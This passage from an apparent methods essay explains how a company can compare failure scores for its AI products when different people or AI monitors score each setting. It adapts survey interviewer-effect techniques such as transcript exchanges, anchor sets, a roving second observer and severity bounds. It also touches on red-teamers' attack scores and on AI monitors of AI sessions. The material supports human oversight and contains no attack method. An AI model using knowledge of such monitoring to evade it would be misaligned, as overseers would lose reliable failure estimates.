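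The exchange assumes that people score a transcript as they would score the session in its own setting. B needs to know what the coding tool is allowed to do, and the transcript has to include everything A saw, such as the files the assistant changed. The company can test the assumption by mixing a few of A's own sessions into the transcripts she receives. If she gives them 5.5 instead of 6, the format has changed her scores, and the company should compare only scores that both monitors gave in that format.

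For red-teamers, an exchange measures standards but not skill at provoking failures. Suppose A and B are red-teamers, and their exchange looks like this:

| | Scored by A | Scored by B |
|---|---|---|
| A's attacks on the coding tool | 6 | 6 |
| B's attacks on customer support | 4 | 4 |

The auditors agree about every transcript, so their scoring standards don't explain the two-point difference. The coding tool may be easier to break, or A may be a better attacker who would also have scored a 6 on customer support.

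To measure skill, both red-teamers have to attack the same target. This could be a test copy of the support assistant with invented customers, which neither client has a reason to keep secret. If A averages 5 against it and B averages 4 in the same amount of time, skill and effort account for about one of the two points, but only if A's advantage is equally large against the coding tool.

### Scoring the same anchor sessions

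Some clients won't release any transcripts, even with the names removed. The company can then compare observers by having them all score the same set of sessions, called anchor material. These could be invented conversations or sessions from a setting with no confidential records. The company can also use anchor material to detect drift in one observer over time.

A and B again report 6 and 4 in their own settings. On the anchor set, A's average is 5 and B's is 4. The adjusted difference between the settings is

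(6 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 1

A new observer can join the comparison later by scoring the same set, and nobody needs access to another client's records.

The method is less precise than an exchange because observers react differently to the anchor set, just as they do to each setting. With 20 anchors, the standard error is 1.07 points. Subtracting the anchor scores improves the comparison only if observers vary more in general severity than in their reactions to the anchor set. They do in the running example, where the variance is 0.64 for severity and 0.21 for interaction and lapses together. If clients will release a few transcripts each, using three from each of the seven settings as anchors reduces the standard error to 0.88 points.

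The more serious risk is that people score anchors differently from live work. Suppose the raw difference between the settings is 2 points, and A is one point stricter than B on the anchors, so the adjusted difference is 1. If A is actually two points stricter on live work, the true difference is zero. If A and B are equally strict on live work, the true difference is 2, and the adjustment has removed half of it. In general, the error equals the change in the strictness gap between the two observers from the anchors to live work, and it can't be detected from the anchor scores.

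The gap might change for several reasons. Invented sessions often contain obvious failures, on which strict and lenient people agree. An observer who recognises a test may be more careful than usual. Live work also provides cues that a file does not. *Beyond pigmentocracy*, a 2026 paper on skin colour and education in Latin America, discusses a survey in which interviewers match each respondent's skin to a colour palette after the interview, so the rating may reflect what they noticed during the conversation as well as the face. The paper also warns that interviewers' tendencies can vary between countries and fieldwork settings. Having all the interviewers rate the same photographs would not reveal either problem.

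So it isn't enough to hide the anchors among ordinary sessions. They should also include plenty of borderline cases.

### A roving second observer

Even if the company's regular observers can't move, it may find one person whom all seven clients will admit for a day or two. That person re-scores a random share of the sessions in every setting without seeing the first scores, much as the back-checkers in Gujarat repeated some of the auditors' measurements.

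Suppose the rover re-scores five of A's 20 coding sessions and five of B's support sessions. On average, she scores A's sessions 0.8 points lower than A did and B's sessions 0.3 points higher than B did. On her scale, the coding tool is at 6 − 0.8 = 5.2 and customer support at 4 + 0.3 = 4.3, a difference of 0.9 points. Her severity cancels out of the difference because it affects both settings. The standard error of the difference is 1.15 points, compared with 1.39 if the company used only her ten scores, because the company can use the regular observers' scores for other sessions to judge whether the five she read in each setting were typical.

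These are the standard errors for comparing two settings when different methods use about the same number of extra scores:

| Method | Extra scores | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 1.41 |
| Exchange of 20 transcripts each way | 40 | 0.71 |
| 20 anchors from elsewhere | 40 | 1.07 |
| 21 anchors, three from each of seven settings | 42 | 0.88 |
| One rover, 20 sessions per setting | 40 | 0.85 |
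| Two rovers, the same 10 sessions per setting | 40 | 0.81 |

A rover is better than an outside anchor set by this measure, and she also scores sessions from the settings themselves. But she is harder to arrange, and every comparison depends on her. If she is unusually strict about code, the coding tool will look worse than it is. The cell averages can't reveal this error, because a design with one rover has no independent checks like the loop sum. A second rover adds six checks. One of the two could be an AI monitor, since it can read sessions from every setting cheaply, but the other should be a person or a model from a different family.

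A company with dozens of settings might add second observers to only some of them. *The anchoring method* describes statistical methods, beginning with Fellegi's work in 1974, for surveys that randomly assign respondents to interviewers in a random subset of areas and use one interviewer in each of the others. Like the German survey on fear of crime, this design can't correct a particular setting's score, but it shows how much observers vary, which helps the company judge how far to trust that score.

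### The anchoring method

If nobody can score extra sessions, the company has only the original reports and whatever else it knows about the sessions. Survey researchers often face this problem. *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting* analysed surveys in Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and the Indian state of Rajasthan that had one interviewer in each area. The researchers couldn't directly separate the interviewer's effect from the area's, so they adjusted for characteristics of the respondents and communities, such as region and nearby abortion services. They accept that their estimates of interviewer effects may still be slightly too high, because these characteristics may not explain all the differences between areas.

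*The anchoring method*, published by Statistics Canada in 2022, uses such characteristics in another way. Its "anchor" is a variable, such as a respondent's age, rather than a set of shared sessions. In a simple example from an early version presented in 2021, two telephone interviewers work different shifts, so one reaches 50 people aged 65 or over and the other reaches 150 younger people. If the first interviewer's respondents report worse health, she may seem to have influenced their answers. But she can't have influenced their ages, so the age difference shows that she interviewed a different group of people.

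The method has four steps:

1. Choose one or more anchors that interviewers can't affect and that are closely related to the answer of interest.
2. If there are several, combine them by using them to predict the answer, and treat the prediction as a single anchor.
3. Fit the anchor and the answer together in one model.
4. Read off how much interviewers vary and, if needed, each interviewer's estimated effect.

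The model in the third step has two equations:

anchor = average anchor + respondent's deviation

answer = average answer + interviewer effect + respondent's deviation

The model treats the two deviations as separate but allows them to be correlated. It includes an interviewer effect only for the answer. When one interviewer's respondents have unusual anchors, the model attributes this to who was assigned to her and predicts that their answers will be unusual too. It counts only the remaining difference in the answers as an interviewer effect.

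#### The simulation

Elliott, West and colleagues (2022), in *La méthode d'ancrage*, the French edition of the paper, tested the method on artificial data in which they knew the true interviewer variance. Each dataset had 30 interviewers with 30 respondents each. Before assigning respondents, the researchers sorted them by a hidden variable, which could stand for time spent at home, so that each interviewer got people who were alike. They generated 200 datasets for each of 18 combinations of conditions. Apart from interviewer effects, the answers had a variance of 1. This table shows by how much each analysis overestimated the interviewer variance:

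| Correlation between the variables | No correction | Ordinary adjustment | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06–0.08 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.03–0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.25–0.27 | 0.05–0.07 | 0.05–0.07 |
| 0.75 | 0.51–0.60 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.08–0.11 |

When the true interviewer variance was 0.1 and the correlation was 0.75, the uncorrected estimate was nearly seven times the true value. Anchoring reduced it to a little under twice the true value.

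Anchoring did no better here than ordinary adjustment, which puts the same characteristics into a regression. It was clearly better at estimating the average answer, but that comparison makes ordinary adjustment look worse than it needs to. In one condition with a true average of 0.5, a test detected that the average wasn't zero in 96 per cent of datasets with anchoring, 81 per cent with no correction and 27 per cent with ordinary adjustment. But the ordinary regression estimated the answer of somebody whose characteristics were all zero, not that of the average respondent. Measuring each characteristic as a difference from its average usually avoids this problem, as Elliott and colleagues explain.

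The simulation also used the same correlation for every pair of variables, so the anchors were strong whenever the hidden variable strongly distorted the assignment. It didn't test severe self-selection with weak anchors, a combination that a company could have.

#### The health survey

The researchers then applied the method to the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, an American telephone survey with about 473,000 interviews in 2012. Respondents rated their own health from 1 to 5. The anchors were age, sex, having a college degree and being white. For each state and the District of Columbia, *The anchoring method* reports how many times larger the variance of average health becomes when the analysis allows for interviewers. A value of 1 means no interviewer effect.

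| Analysis | Average | Range | States with a lower value than under no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.06 | 1.00–8.45 | – |
| Ordinary adjustment | 1.85 | 0.90–4.17 | 60.8% |
| Anchoring | 1.51 | 1.00–3.72 | 88.2% |

If the anchors are sound, about half of the apparent interviewer effect came from which respondents each interviewer was assigned. But nobody knows the true values for a real survey, so a lower estimate isn't necessarily more accurate.

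### What could be an anchor for an AI system?

A suitable anchor for an AI system would be something in the logs that is related to the assistant's failures but that the observer can't influence, such as the number of tool errors, how often the user had to repeat a request, or whether the user complained within a week. This works for monitors because they can't affect most of what is in the logs. Anchors for a red-teamer, who can affect the logs, would have to come from elsewhere, such as the assistant's results on a fixed set of automated attacks.

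Suppose users repeat a request three times per session in the coding tool and once in customer support. Within each setting, each additional repeat is associated with a score half a point higher. From the logs, we would then expect a difference of 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1 point between the settings. A and B reported a difference of 2 points, so under the model the remaining point comes from the observers.

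This correction can go badly wrong. If the coding tool writes insecure code, users may accept it without repeating anything, and A may be the only one who notices. The model would then attribute her discovery to strictness, and the company would subtract it. The correction is least reliable where the logs miss failures, but if the logs captured every failure, the observers would be unnecessary. With one observer per setting, the scores can't show whether A is strict or has found failures that the logs missed.

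Another limitation is that the method was designed to estimate how much interviewers vary and what the overall average is, not which of two areas is worse. The simulation also used 30 interviewers, far more than the seven observers here. *The anchoring method* says that it doesn't replace random assignment, and recommends adjusting for as many characteristics as possible and reporting the uncertainty when there is no good anchor.

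The company's knowledge of its observers can't replace rotation either. In pilot data from *The Perils of Straying from Protocol*, two female interviewers' results differed from each other as much as either's did from the male interviewer's. Likewise, two clinicians' observations could differ as much as a clinician's and a programmer's.

### Putting a bound on the difference

A company that can't correct for severity can still ask how large a difference in severity would change its conclusion. If it believes that the two observers differ by at most D points, and the reported difference is d, then

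d − D ≤ true difference ≤ d + D

A and B reported 6 and 4, so d = 2. If D = 1.5, the coding tool is between 0.5 and 3.5 points worse than customer support. If D = 2.5, the true difference is between −0.5 and 4.5 points, so either setting could be the worse one.

| Conclusion | D = 1.5 | D = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The coding tool is worse | Survives | Fails |
| The coding tool is at least one point worse | Fails | Fails |
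| Customer support is not more than one point worse | Survives | Survives |

The company can therefore fix the coding tool first if it is confident in the smaller D. With the larger D, it can rule out only that customer support is much worse. Once D reaches 2, the reported difference between the two settings, the company can no longer tell which is worse. Publishing this threshold lets readers who disagree about D draw their own conclusions.

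These limits leave out session noise. With 20 sessions per setting, noise adds a margin of 1.24 points at each end, so the lower limit for D = 1.5 falls from 0.5 to −0.74 and we can no longer tell which setting scores higher. With 200 sessions per setting, the margin is 0.39 and the lower limit is 0.11, so the order is clear again. Running more sessions reduces the noise but not D.

#### How to choose D

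D has to cover the difference between A's severity on code and B's severity on customer support, so it includes interaction as well as general severity. With the variances from the running example and randomly assigned observers, about one pair in four would differ by more than 1.5 points, and about one in twenty by more than 2.5. Setting D to 2.5 is therefore safer than setting it to 1.5.

A real company won't know these variances, but research on interviewers gives a rough idea of how large they can be. *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers* studied 16 interviewers, each of whom conducted at least 60 interviews, in three Zambian border towns. On average, differences between interviewers accounted for one-sixth of the variance in answers, even after adjusting for the town. In the running example, severity and interaction also make up one-sixth of the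 variance among sessions in the same setting (0.80 out of 4.80).

For questions about violence and psychological ill-health, the Zambian figure was almost one-third, despite careful training. If AI observers differed that much, D would have to be about 3.9 to cover 95 per cent of pairs, and a reported difference of 2 would not show which setting is worse. *Interviewer effects on underreporting of traditional contraceptive use*, a study of an Indian survey from 2019 to 2021, attributes about 29 per cent of the variability to interviewers, 19 per cent to districts and 13 per cent to smaller sampling areas. These surveys asked people about private subjects and did not measure AI auditors, but they are a reason to be cautious about a small D.

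The company should choose D before it sees the reports, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick a value that preserves the result it wants. For red-teamers, D also has to cover differences in skill and effort, which may make it too large to be useful.

Sometimes the company knows which observer is stricter. If A asked to work on the coding tool because she distrusts it, and the company is confident that she is between 0 and 1.5 points stricter than B, the upper limit on the true difference falls from 3.5 points to 2, but the lower limit stays at 0.5. To raise the lower limit, the company needs evidence that A is less than 1.5 points stricter than B, and five exchanged transcripts would be a start.
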